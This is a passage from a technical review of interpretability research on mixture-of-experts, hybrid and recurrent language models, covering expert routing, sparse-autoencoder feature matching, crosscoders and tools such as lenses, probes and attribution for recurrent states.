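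The study's other evidence comes from written explanations. Its method, RouterInterp, gives a language model examples for each of an expert's 45 most useful features, including cases where the router selected the expert and cases where it didn't. The model combines these into one description, which another model uses to predict whether the expert runs in each of 100 new passages. The expert actually runs in 15 of them.

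| Source of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b (F1) | OLMoE-1B-7B (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Descriptions by Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Always predicting "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |

A description that covers many features is clearly better than the alternatives, but it is also longer, and the extra length could help whether an expert has one broad domain or many unrelated roles. A score of 0.49 still leaves much of the routing unexplained, and more than half of the positive predictions are wrong in gpt-oss-20b. New descriptions written with Herbst and colleagues' method score much lower here than their narrow-task labels did in the original test, partly because this test includes passages to which the expert responds only moderately.

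Some of the descriptions illustrate the hypothesis well. One expert responds to C and C++ preprocessor directives and also to spices and herbs, and another to medical conditions and electronic components. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, a study of six MoE designs, suggests that a token's path, the sequence of experts that process it across layers, is easier to interpret than any single expert. It reports that individual experts remain polysemantic, while paths group tokens by function, even across languages. A colon, for instance, can follow different paths depending on its role.

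### How much do the answers conflict?

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers measure specialization differently. Suppose an expert runs on 45% of the tokens in mathematical text and 12.5% of all other tokens, and mathematics makes up 5% of the corpus. The difference of 0.325 exceeds Bandarkar and colleagues' threshold of 0.3, so they would call it a mathematics expert. But only about 16% of the tokens it processes are mathematical. If the other 84% come from many unrelated topics, it would also be accurate to describe the expert as a bundle.

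The studies also examined different things in different models:

| Study | What it measured | Models (experts per layer) | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | Experts shared by two uses of a word or by two words | Six, from Mixtral (8) to DeepSeek-R1 (256) | None |
| Bandarkar and colleagues | Routing averaged over whole texts | Four, including gpt-oss-20b (32) and Qwen3-30B-A3B (128) | Boosting task experts |
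| Do and colleagues | Influential tokens within one subject | Ten, including gpt-oss and Qwen3 | Boosting high-scoring experts |
| *The Illusion of Specialization* | Mostly the last token of a question | OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite (64), Qwen3-30B-A3B (128) | Masking committees in one model |
| Lasy and colleagues | Features that predict selection | gpt-oss-20b (32), OLMoE (64) | None |

Studies still disagree about how much routing in Qwen3-30B-A3B depends on the subject of the text. *The Illusion of Specialization* reports that it barely changes with the subject, while Bandarkar and colleagues found that routing for mathematics and medicine differs from routing for general text, most of all in the middle layers. The average over all tokens is better evidence for claims about how the model processes a whole text.

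The number of experts could explain more of the disagreement. Lasy and colleagues cite work in which routing becomes easier to interpret with many more experts. Their own models have only 32 and 64 experts per layer, while DeepSeek-V3 has 256. Its experts might be less mixed, but the model would still have far more features than experts, so each expert would have to handle many of them. Only one study in the table, by Olson and colleagues, includes a model with 256 experts per layer. Their experiments show that meaning affects its routing but don't identify what any expert does.

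### What the answers imply for findings from dense models

If each expert specialized in one subject, a mechanism found in the feed-forward layers of a dense model would probably have several counterparts in an MoE model, one for each subject. For example, a circuit for comparing two numbers, traced on arithmetic problems, might use different experts in a medical report. Researchers would have to replicate each finding in every subject. This is less of a worry because the evidence for such strict specialization is weak, but some experts are used more often for certain kinds of text, so there is good reason to test more than one kind.

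To the extent that tokens and syntax determine routing, the choice of experts depends more on a prompt's wording than on its subject. In a patching experiment, replacing a name with another name should change the routing less than replacing it with a pronoun, especially in early layers, where token identity predicts routing best. Experimenters can reduce these changes by choosing replacements that are routed to the same experts as the original.

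Interpretability findings would transfer more easily if the model had a true standing committee, a fixed group of experts that processes most tokens, as the feed-forward weights in a dense model do. Researchers could look for familiar mechanisms in those experts first. The evidence so far justifies this approach only at positions where prompts end the same way. Transfer would also be easier if experts had narrow tasks, since a single expert could then correspond to a small group of neurons in a dense model.

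The multilingual results are the best example of a finding that carries over. Earlier work on dense models had found representations shared between languages in the middle layers and language-specific processing near the input and output. Bandarkar and colleagues found the same arrangement in MoE routing, at roughly the same depths. The particular experts did not carry over from one model to another, so researchers had to search for them in each model.

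If each expert handles a bundle of unrelated things, features in the residual stream are a better starting point than experts for most comparisons with dense models. The router applies a linear map to that stream to choose experts, and SAE features predict its choices fairly well. Removing an expert to disable one behavior would then be much like removing a polysemantic neuron, because it could affect unrelated behaviors too. For example, removing the expert for preprocessor directives might also affect what the model knows about spices.

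## Do sparse autoencoders find the same features in different architectures?

Small transformers and small recurrent models seem to have mostly the same features. Changing the architecture alters them only slightly more than retraining the same architecture does. It is still unclear whether dense and MoE models also have mostly the same features, because the study that counted their shared and separate features used an unreliable definition of "shared" and had no baseline.

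### Matching features by when they are active

Researchers can't match the SAE features of two models by their directions, because each residual stream has its own axes and often its own width. They can compare when the features are active. They run both models on the same text, record every feature's activation on every token, and correlate feature i of the first model with feature j of the second:

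r(i, j) = mean of [ (aᵢ − mean aᵢ) · (bⱼ − mean bⱼ) ] / (σ(aᵢ) · σ(bⱼ))

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the two features' activations on a token, and σ is the standard deviation over all tokens. The match score of feature i is its highest correlation with any feature in the other dictionary.

Suppose a transformer has a feature for the word "river", and the other model has three candidates for a match.

| Token | Transformer feature | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 |
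|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| river | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| broke | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| river | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| bank | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Correlation** | | 0.93 | 0.65 | −0.46 |

Candidate 1 is the best match, so the transformer feature scores 0.93. Candidate 2 is a broader feature that also responds to "bank".

The score has some weaknesses. Several features can have the same best match, and searching from the second model to the first can give different results. A larger dictionary also offers more candidates, which raises the best score even if the models are no more alike. And the score depends only on what activates a feature, so two features can match perfectly and still affect the output differently.

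### Two autoencoders on the same model also disagree

A low match score between two architectures may come from randomness in SAE training rather than from the architectures. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same model, with the same data in the same order, varying only the SAEs' random starting weights. Both SAEs in a pair read the same activations, so the directions of their features can be compared. Paulo and Belrose matched the features one to one and counted a feature as shared if its direction and its match's had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder, which detects features, and the decoder, which writes them back.

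SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features each, shared only 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per SAE, the figure was 30%. Across nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the others. Many of these features had clear meanings, so a single SAE misses real features as well as producing spurious ones.

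Agreement across seeds also depends on the type of SAE. Older SAEs add a penalty on the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty), while TopK SAEs set all but the k largest activations to zero. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. It counted a feature as found again if any decoder direction in another SAE was similar enough. By this looser standard, 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, but it was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens. An L1 penalty nearly eliminated unstable features but made the reconstruction less accurate.

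The unstable features were mostly rare and tied to surface details such as substrings and punctuation. Removing them did little damage to the model's predictions. Together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs often find the same region but divide it differently. If so, matching features one by one will understate how similar two models are.

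Almost none of the features from SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights were stable, yet automatic descriptions of them could still score well. Finding a sensible-looking feature in two architectures is therefore weak evidence on its own. A comparison needs at least two baselines: the disagreement between two SAEs trained on one model, and the disagreement between SAEs trained on two training runs of one architecture. Only disagreement beyond the second baseline can come from the architecture.

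### Transformers and Mamba

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, a recurrent model. The two models have the same residual stream width, tokenizer and training text. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features and an L1 penalty after every layer of each model, then ran the models on a million tokens of web text. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the best match in any layer of Mamba.

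| Comparison | What differs | Average match score |
|---|---|---|
| Two sets of SAEs on one Pythia model | SAE training | 0.81 |
| Two training runs of Pythia | SAE training and model training | 0.76 |
| Pythia and Mamba | SAE training, model training and architecture | 0.74 |

The random element in SAE training accounts for most of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1. Retraining the model lowers the average score by a further 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.02 more. Individual features vary more, with the score in Mamba minus the score in the second Pythia model falling between −0.22 and 0.14 for 90% of Pythia features. The same search on neurons instead of SAE features found almost no similarity, so a researcher who compared only neurons would have concluded that the two models have little in common.

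The comparison slightly favors Mamba because it has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so the search covered about 590,000 candidate features in Mamba and about 295,000 in the second Pythia model. Features in neighboring layers are often near copies, which limits the advantage, but even a small bias matters when the gap is only 0.02. The true effect of the architecture could be a few hundredths larger.

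More than 30% of Pythia features had a match above 0.95, but these were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Detecting these features would help any model that reads the same tokens. More complex features, which respond to a theme or a grammatical structure, usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and most features below 0.2 had no clear meaning. Complex features also matched less well between the two Pythia models, so their lower scores aren't specific to Mamba.

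The features also appeared in a similar order across the layers. A Pythia feature in layer 3 of 12 most often had its match near layer 6 of 24 in Mamba. In the reverse search, from Mamba to Pythia, Mamba's first seven layers tended to match Pythia's first three, so simple features took up a larger share of Mamba's layers. Relative depth is a reasonable first guess for where to find a matching feature, at least for these two models. Wang, Ge and colleagues repeated the experiment with RWKV, another recurrent design, and got similar but slightly lower scores.

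### The off-by-one induction circuit

Wang, Ge and colleagues also traced how Mamba performs induction, using sequences of the form A B … A, which the model should continue with B. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that lets a change spread only along chosen connections, and measured how far the logit of B fell.

Patching layer 17's recurrent state just before the second A lowered the logit by 8 to 10. Patching layer 20's lowered it by at most 2, and patching most other layers had little effect. The researchers then patched layer 17 at single positions near the first A, before and after its short convolution. The table gives the range of average changes for sequences in which the two As were 8 to 128 tokens apart.

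| Patched activation | Corrupted token | At A | At B | One token after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the convolution | A | −8.3 to −11.4 | −1.5 to 0.7 | 0.0 to 0.2 |
| Before the convolution | B | 0.0 | −9.1 to −15.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| After the convolution | B | 0.0 | 0.0 | −9.1 to −16.8 |

In Mamba, information about A and B is at their own positions before the convolution. The convolution combines the two, and the pair enters the recurrent state one token late, at the position after B. In a transformer, the previous-token head stores "preceded by A" at B itself. Wang, Ge and colleagues call Mamba's version off-by-one. They saw the same delay when the model had to identify an indirect object, and they don't know why it occurs.

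They conclude that both architectures run the same induction algorithm. The roles of the convolution and the recurrent state match what Arora and colleagues found in much smaller models. But the architectures keep the pair at different positions. A researcher who patched the input to Mamba's state only at B, where the transformer keeps the pair, would find no effect and might wrongly conclude that the layer isn't involved.

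### A near-perfect match without a baseline

A more recent comparison reports almost total agreement, but it's much weaker evidence. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They ignored the strength of activations and used the Jaccard similarity:

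J = (tokens on which both features are active) / (tokens on which at least one is active)

In the river example, J is 1 for candidate 1 and 2/3 for candidate 2. For each feature in Mamba's middle layer, the researchers took the highest J with any feature in Pythia's middle layer. They called the Mamba feature "aligned" if that J was above 0.35, and they report that 12,285 of the 12,288 Mamba features (99.98%) were aligned.

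But all the best scores lay between 0.234 and 0.411, and the researchers chose the threshold after seeing that range. If two features are active equally often, a J of 0.35 means that only about 52% of their active tokens coincide, and the study's highest score, 0.411, means 58%. This partial overlap falls well short of the "near-identical latent geometries" that the paper describes.

It's also odd that nearly every feature got almost the same score, since the scores in *Towards Universality* ranged from below 0.2 to above 0.95. This may be because the Mamba features aren't very sparse. A feature that is active on 40% of all tokens has a J of 0.40 with any feature that is always active, whatever the two represent. Shifting one model's activations along the text, out of line with the other's, would show what scores arise by chance. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they have no chance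 distribution, and they have no seed baseline either.

The dictionaries also differ in size, which the researchers name as their main limitation. Pythia's has 32,768 features, 64 times the width of its residual stream, while Mamba's has 12,288, 16 times the width of its own. The larger Pythia dictionary gives each Mamba feature more chances of a good match, and the smaller Mamba dictionary may have to merge unrelated features.

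The second effect undermines the paper's most interesting observation. One Mamba feature responds to times in tables, slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters in a Spanish film title. Its best match in Pythia responds only to line breaks after times in tables. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's fixed-size state forces it to combine such details. But they base this on a single pair of features, and a dictionary with fewer than half as many features could produce the same result.

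At the opposite extreme, *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found only 5% of features transferable between Mamba and a transformer. Its autoencoder compresses 768 activations into 230 instead of expanding them into a large dictionary, so it isn't designed to separate individual features. The 5% and the 99.98% reflect the methods more than the models. Of the three studies, *Towards Universality* deserves by far the most weight, because it measured how much disagreement to expect when the architecture stays the same.

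### Crosscoders: one dictionary for two models

Matching happens after training, when the two dictionaries may already have divided the same information differently. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for both models. Each feature i has a single activation fᵢ for a piece of text, but two decoder vectors, dᵢ(A) and dᵢ(B), which write the feature into the reconstructions of the two models' activations:

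reconstruction of A = Σ fᵢ · dᵢ(A)

reconstruction of B = Σ fᵢ · dᵢ(B)

In the basic version, training minimizes

error(A)² + error(B)² + λ · Σ fᵢ · ( |dᵢ(A)| + |dᵢ(B)| )

where |d| is the length of a vector and λ controls sparsity. If a feature is useful only for model A, its vector for B should shrink toward zero.

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, used this method to compare a dense model with an MoE model. Both had five layers and the same number of active parameters. The researchers trained them on the same billion tokens, in equal parts scientific papers, code and simple English stories, and then trained a crosscoder on the output of the third layer. They classified the features by the relative length of their decoder vectors:

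Δ = ½ · [ ( |d(dense)| − |d(MoE)| ) / (the larger of the two lengths) + 1 ]

A feature with equal lengths in both models gets 0.5, while one with a length of 1 in the dense model and 0.2 in the MoE model gets 0.9.

A standard crosscoder worked badly, labeling many features as shared although their decoder vectors in the two models were nearly perpendicular. The researchers therefore reserved part of the dictionary for features with the same decoder vector in both models and gave these a lower sparsity penalty. Earlier comparisons of a model with its fine-tuned version had set that penalty at 10 to 20% of the ordinary one, but here reconstruction was poor until the researchers raised it to about 70%. They also switched to keeping only the strongest activations in each batch. The final crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance in the activations.

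| Class | Δ | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-only | 0 to 0.3 | 910 | 4% |
| Shared | 0.3 to 0.7 | 18,940 | 82% |
| Dense-only | 0.7 to 1 | 3,226 | 14% |

Measured by Δ, the two models share most of their features, and the dense model has three and a half times as many features of its own as the MoE model. But the count of shared features is unreliable because Δ depends only on the lengths of the vectors, not their directions. The reserved features point the same way in both models because the researchers built them to. Most of the other "shared" features don't, and some point in exactly opposite directions.

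Low similarity alone would prove little, since two separately trained models need not use the same axes. Opposite directions are a bigger problem because they can hide a difference between the models. Suppose a reserved feature adds the vector v to both reconstructions, and another feature adds v to the dense model's and −v to the MoE model's. When both are active at strength 1, they add 2v to the dense model's reconstruction and nothing to the MoE model's. Together they describe something that only the dense model represents, yet each feature's two vectors have equal lengths, and each feature counts as shared. Nobody knows how many of the 18,940 features work like this.

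The counts for the other two classes are also uncertain. When researchers compare a model with its fine-tuned version, Δ usually forms three separate peaks, one for shared features and one for each model's own features. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati found no such clear peaks, so moving the cutoffs from 0.3 and 0.7 would change the counts. A difference in the overall size of the two models' activations could also make one model's decoder vectors longer, and the paper doesn't describe rescaling them. Most importantly, the paper has no baseline comparing two dense models trained from different seeds, which might also show several thousand features specific to one model.

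The paper concludes that MoE models develop more specialized representations, while dense models spread information over broader features. But its activity data seem to point the other way. Features that are active more often are usually broader, and MoE-only features were active more often than shared ones, while dense-only features were active less often. The researchers haven't yet examined what the features respond to, which would test the conclusion directly.

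### Crosscoders on larger models

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) explain in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that ordinary crosscoders tend to find shared features because a feature that reduces the error for both models lowers the training loss more than one that helps a single model. They therefore reserve some features for each model and fix those features' decoder vectors for the other model at zero. On synthetic data where the correct answers were known, this method found more of the features that belonged to only one model, but it usually produced more false alarms too.

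One of their two comparisons is between gpt-oss-20b, an MoE model, and a dense 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that DeepSeek trained further. In gpt-oss-20b they found a feature that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Suppressing it stopped the refusals, while strengthening it made the model refuse to give a sandwich recipe. In the Qwen3-based model they found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

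These differences are more likely to come from the developers' training than from expert routing. The method also can't measure how much two architectures differ, because the researchers decide in advance how many features to reserve for each model, here 5%. Most of the reserved features didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior. Some findings also depended on the random seed. In the other comparison, between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, a feature for American exceptionalism appeared in two of three otherwise identical runs.

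Jiralerspong and Bricken caution that if a feature for some concept is "exclusive" to Qwen, Llama may still have learned the concept but have no matching direction for it. A count of exclusive features therefore measures differences in representation, and would overstate how much two models differ in what they have learned.

### Fitting a hybrid model to an existing dictionary

The best recent evidence on recurrent layers comes from *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026), which trained one dictionary for four transformers with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. Training selects the active features using all four models jointly half the time and one randomly chosen model the other half, so that the dictionary also works for a single model. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance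 as separate SAEs did.

The researchers then froze the dictionary and tried to add other models by training only a new encoder and decoder for each. One was Qwen3.5-2B, a hybrid in which three of every four layers are recurrent. With the shared dictionary, it reached 97.2% of the variance explained by a dedicated SAE. When they left out each of the four transformers in turn and added it later, the average was 97.9%. Hunyuan-1.8B, a transformer from another company, reached 101%. So the hybrid fits a dictionary made for transformers almost as well as another transformer does.

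This comparison is more useful than a raw match score because the transformers provide a baseline without recurrent layers. However, training pushes each new encoder toward the features that the original models select, so the comparison doesn't prove that the hybrid would have learned the same features independently. The evidence also covers only English text and a single depth, about 85% of the way through each model.

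The features matched less closely in their effects on predictions. Ognev and colleagues scored how strongly each feature promotes particular output tokens and compared the scores between the four original models. The average correlation was only 0.48, even though descriptions of features written for one model often fitted the others well.

### What Qwen-Scope makes possible

Until 2026, researchers who wanted to compare dense, MoE and hybrid models usually had to train the SAEs first. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) removes much of that work by providing TopK SAEs for the residual stream after every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Five of the models are dense and two are MoE. The Qwen3 models use softmax attention in every layer, while the Qwen3.5 models are hybrids.

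Four of the seven models have residual streams of width 2,048. Their SAEs also share the same settings, with about 32,000 features, of which 50 are active per token.

| | Dense | MoE |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention only | Qwen3-1.7B (28 layers) | Qwen3-30B-A3B (48 layers) |
| Hybrid | Qwen3.5-2B (24 layers) | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (40 layers) |

Qwen-Scope avoids the unequal dictionaries that spoiled the comparison of Pythia-70M and Mamba-130M, but no published study appears to have used it for a controlled comparison of architectures. The Qwen Team demonstrates practical uses, such as suppressing a Chinese-language feature to stop a model from switching languages partway through an English answer. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses SAEs for Qwen and other models to study how a model's output language is determined, and *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) examines specialization among experts.

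A controlled comparison could start with the top row of the table. A researcher would run both models on the same text and find the best match for each feature, searching the same number of layers at similar relative depths. They should pair the features using one set of texts and score the pairs on another, so that chance matches don't inflate the scores. They should also report results separately by how often the features are active and how complex they are, since simple features match well almost everywhere.

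The baselines would take more work. Qwen-Scope offers SAEs with different numbers of active features but none that differ only in random seed, so someone would have to train those. The two models differ in size and depth as well as routing. Comparing Qwen3-1.7B with the dense Qwen3-8B would give an idea of how much size alone matters, but this would also require new SAEs because the released dictionary for the 8B model is twice as large.

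Repeating the dense–MoE comparison in the bottom row would test whether any effect of routing also appears in hybrids. Comparing the rows is less informative about recurrent layers, because Qwen3.5 is also a later generation with different training, including training on images, and any of these changes could affect the features. The SAEs also read only the residual stream, so they would miss information held in the recurrent state. *WriteSAE* (2026) develops separate autoencoders for that state.

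If many features match, the next step is to strengthen or remove each feature in a matched pair and compare the effects on the models' outputs. Researchers would still need controlled training runs of all three designs to get a firm answer about architecture. Those runs would be affordable with models as small as the ones in the crosscoder study.

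## Can existing tools read the memory of recurrent layers?

Probes, steering vectors and other tools that read the residual stream work on recurrent models almost unchanged. But a recurrent layer also carries a state from token to token, and reading that state takes new tools because it can contain information the layer hasn't yet added to the residual stream. Most of the evidence for these new tools comes from small models, and the most detailed tool failed its main test when its developer moved from a model with 0.8 billion parameters to one with 4 billion.

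### How a recurrent layer stores context

Softmax attention keeps a separate key and value for every earlier token. Linear attention, the family to which Qwen3.5's recurrent layers belong, combines them all in one matrix S of fixed size. In the simplest version, each token adds the product of its value and its key to the matrix, and the layer reads the matrix by multiplying it with the current query:

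Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ

output = Sₜ qₜ

If all the keys have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, a query equal to one of them returns exactly the value stored with it. But this version never removes anything, so outdated content accumulates.

In *Gated Delta Networks*, Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) proposed the gated delta rule, which Qwen3.5 uses:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

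Here, I is the identity matrix, and α and β are numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the current token. The layer looks up the value the state returns for the new key and removes a share β of it. It then scales the rest of the state by α and adds a share β of the new value. An α near 0 clears the whole memory, while an α near 1 leaves everything intact except what was stored under the current key.

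Suppose a text contains a door code, then a room number, then a new door code. The key for "door" is (1, 0), the key for "room" is (0, 1), and α and β are both 1.

| Write | Value | First row of S | Second row of S | "Door" returns | "Room" returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door code | (3, 1) | 3, 0 | 1, 0 | (3, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Room number | (2, 5) | 3, 2 | 1, 5 | (3, 1) | (2, 5) |
| New door code | (4, 0) | 4, 2 | 0, 5 | (4, 0) | (2, 5) |

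The third write sets the first column to zero and then fills it with the new value, so the old code is gone and the room number is unaffected.

Mamba-2 has the decay but not the targeted erasure:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ

With α = 1, "door" would now return (7, 1), the sum of the two codes. With α = 0.5 for the third write, it would return (5.5, 0.5), which is closer to the new code, but the room number would also fade to (1, 2.5). Mamba-2 can weaken an old entry only by weakening all the others too. Yang and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters to compare the rules. As the text grew from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, Mamba-2's accuracy at retrieving a passkey fell from 99.2% to 30.4%, while Gated DeltaNet's fell from 98.4% to 91.8%.

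According to *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026), Qwen3.5's recurrent layers store both the matrix and a short history of recent inputs for a convolution. This history affects what the layer writes and what it reads, so patching only the matrix from one run into another leaves part of the second run's original memory in place.

### What the researcher loses

A recurrent layer computes no attention weights that researchers could plot as a map of earlier tokens. For Mamba-2 it is possible to derive such a map by expanding the recurrence:

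output at t = Σ (αₛ₊₁ · … · αₜ) · (kₛ · qₜ) · vₛ, over all tokens s up to t

The number in front of vₛ works like an attention weight, although it can be negative and the weights don't sum to one. In Gated DeltaNet, the weight also depends on every key written between vₛ and the lookup, because later writes can erase earlier ones. In the example, the first door code has a weight of 1 in a lookup of "door" before the layer writes the new code, and 0 afterward.

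The shared matrix can also mix stored values together. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, each head's state has 128 rows and 128 columns, so it has room for at most 128 perpendicular keys. In a longer text, some keys have to overlap, and reading one value then brings in parts of others. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) notes that many tokens can contribute to the same entries of the state, so an entry need not correspond to any particular word or fact. The state can also lose information entirely, so when a probe finds nothing, the information may be gone or it may be stored in a form that the probe can't read.

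### Steering, lenses and probes

Recurrent layers, like attention layers, add their output to a residual stream. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) therefore tried three existing tools on Mamba and RWKV, with transformers of similar size for comparison.

The first was steering. The researchers averaged the residual stream over answers that show a behavior, subtracted the average over answers that don't, and added the difference back while the model ran. This changed the probability of a behavior by at most 0.15 in Mamba-2.8B and 0.2 in BTLM-3B, a transformer trained on the same text. Steering had little effect on sycophancy in either model.

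Paulo and colleagues also computed the same difference from the recurrent state. Adding it to the state once, just before the reply, was enough to make RWKV tell a story about dogs in French, whereas ordinary steering adds its vector at every token. Steering the state and the residual stream together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, possibly because changing the residual stream already alters the state.

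The second tool, the logit lens, applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer to show which token the model would predict from there. The tuned lens first applies a correction learned for that layer. As in transformers, the tuned lens gave better predictions than the logit lens, and predictions improved with depth. In Mamba's early layers, both lenses mostly return the current input token because Mamba uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them, not because it is recurrent.

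For the third, the researchers fine-tuned Mamba to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained only on prompts with "Alice", where the model answered correctly, could still read the correct answer from the residual stream in Bob's prompts. This also worked in the transformer.

### Where Mamba recalls a fact

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, compared Mamba-2.8B with Pythia-2.8B. They took prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", replaced the subject with Pelé, and patched in single activations from the original run. Their measure is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

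effect = (p(patched) − p(corrupted)) / (p(original) − p(corrupted))

Averaged over 400 facts, restoring the residual stream had a strong effect at the last subject token in the early and middle layers, and at the last prompt token in the later layers. Earlier work had found the same two places in GPT models. In Mamba, the switch between them came at around layer 46 of 64 and was sharper than in Pythia.

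Transformers and Mamba differ in which components matter at these places. In a transformer, the feed-forward layers matter at the subject and attention at the end of the prompt. Mamba has no separate feed-forward layers, and Sharma and colleagues found no component that matters only at the subject. The output of the recurrence behaves like attention, with a strong effect only at the end. The final projection of each Mamba block, which writes to the residual stream, matters in both places. Qwen3.5 has feed-forward layers, so its recall could look more like a transformer's than Mamba's does.

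Fact editing carried over to Mamba once the researchers chose a new target. ROME, which changes one fact by making a small update to one weight matrix, normally edits a feed-forward layer. In Mamba, it worked on any of three projections across a range of early and middle layers, and it worked best on the final projection. A simple linear map from subject to answer retrieved more than half of the facts for a similar number of relations in both models, 10 of 26 in Mamba and 11 in Pythia.

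Attention knockout, which blocks one token from passing information to another, was harder to adapt. Mamba's convolution and the nonlinear function after it mix neighboring tokens before they enter the state, so there is no single connection between two tokens to block. Sharma and colleagues instead replaced a token's input to the recurrence with an average, which hides the token from everything that follows. Hiding the subject did the most damage in the early layers and again around layers 43 to 48, consistent with the patching results. But this method can't isolate what reaches the final token directly, because the tokens in between lose the information too. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) later adapted knockout more closely, using the mathematical relationship between Mamba and attention.

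Sharma and colleagues suggest that predicting text from left to right produces this arrangement regardless of architecture, because the end of the subject is the first point at which a model can recognize it. That's plausible, but they tested only one model of each type.

### Rebuilding the attention map

*Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) expanded the recurrences of Mamba, RWKV and Griffin into token-to-token maps like the one above. But each channel in Mamba-1 has its own map, and a model with 370 million parameters has 48 layers of 1,024 channels.

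*LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) reduced these to one map per layer. It adds up everything that token j contributes to the layer's output at token i, across all channels, and uses the length of the resulting vector as the score. The nonlinear function after the convolution is a problem here too. Its output for a sum of tokens isn't the sum of its outputs for each token, but LaTIM treats it as if it were, and the resulting error grows with depth, from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last third. Retraining a model without the function removed the error and barely affected translation quality (83.3 against 83.4 on the COMET scale), but researchers can't do that to a model someone else has released.

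To test the maps, Pitorro and Treviso trained small models to repeat a string of 50 tokens. Each copied token should depend on its original, so the correct map is roughly a diagonal line. For Mamba-2, LaTIM separated the diagonal from the rest with an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.79 for an earlier method, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Mamba-1, the gain was small, from 0.84 to 0.88. In translation, the maps also matched the alignment between source and translated words much better than earlier maps did. Both tests compare the map with what a sensible model should do, but neither removes the highlighted tokens to check that the model depends on them.

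*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much chosen prompt tokens affect a response, and it works with Gated DeltaNet as well as softmax attention. It computes the log-probability of a fixed response twice, once with the original prompt and once with the chosen tokens masked. It then works backward through the network, including every update to the recurrent state, to divide the difference among those tokens. At each step it uses the ratio of the actual changes between the two runs instead of the slope at one point, so the tokens' scores add up exactly to the measured difference.

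On the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B, DeltaTrace beat an earlier method, FlashTrace, on 9 of 13 tasks by one deletion-based measure and 12 of 13 by another. DeltaTrace is the better choice for finding which words a hybrid's answer depends on. Its answer isn't unique, though, because when two inputs to an operation change together, the method has to split their joint effect between them by convention. It also gives totals for input tokens, so finding which layer's state carried the information still requires patching.

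### Reading words from the state

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, built a version of the logit lens for the recurrent state. Their Jacobian lens measures how small changes to the state affect the final residual stream, averaged over 1,000 passages. This gives a linear map from the state to token scores without training on labeled concepts.

One of their prompts is "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with". Mamba-2 answers correctly, and at the end of "Needle" the lens finds the unstated concept "Seattle" in both the recurrent state and the residual stream. As the model processes "its northern border", "Seattle" drops out of the top 100 tokens in the residual stream at every layer, but it remains the top token in the layer 28 state until the end of the prompt. Reading only the residual stream would therefore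 suggest that the model had dropped the concept.

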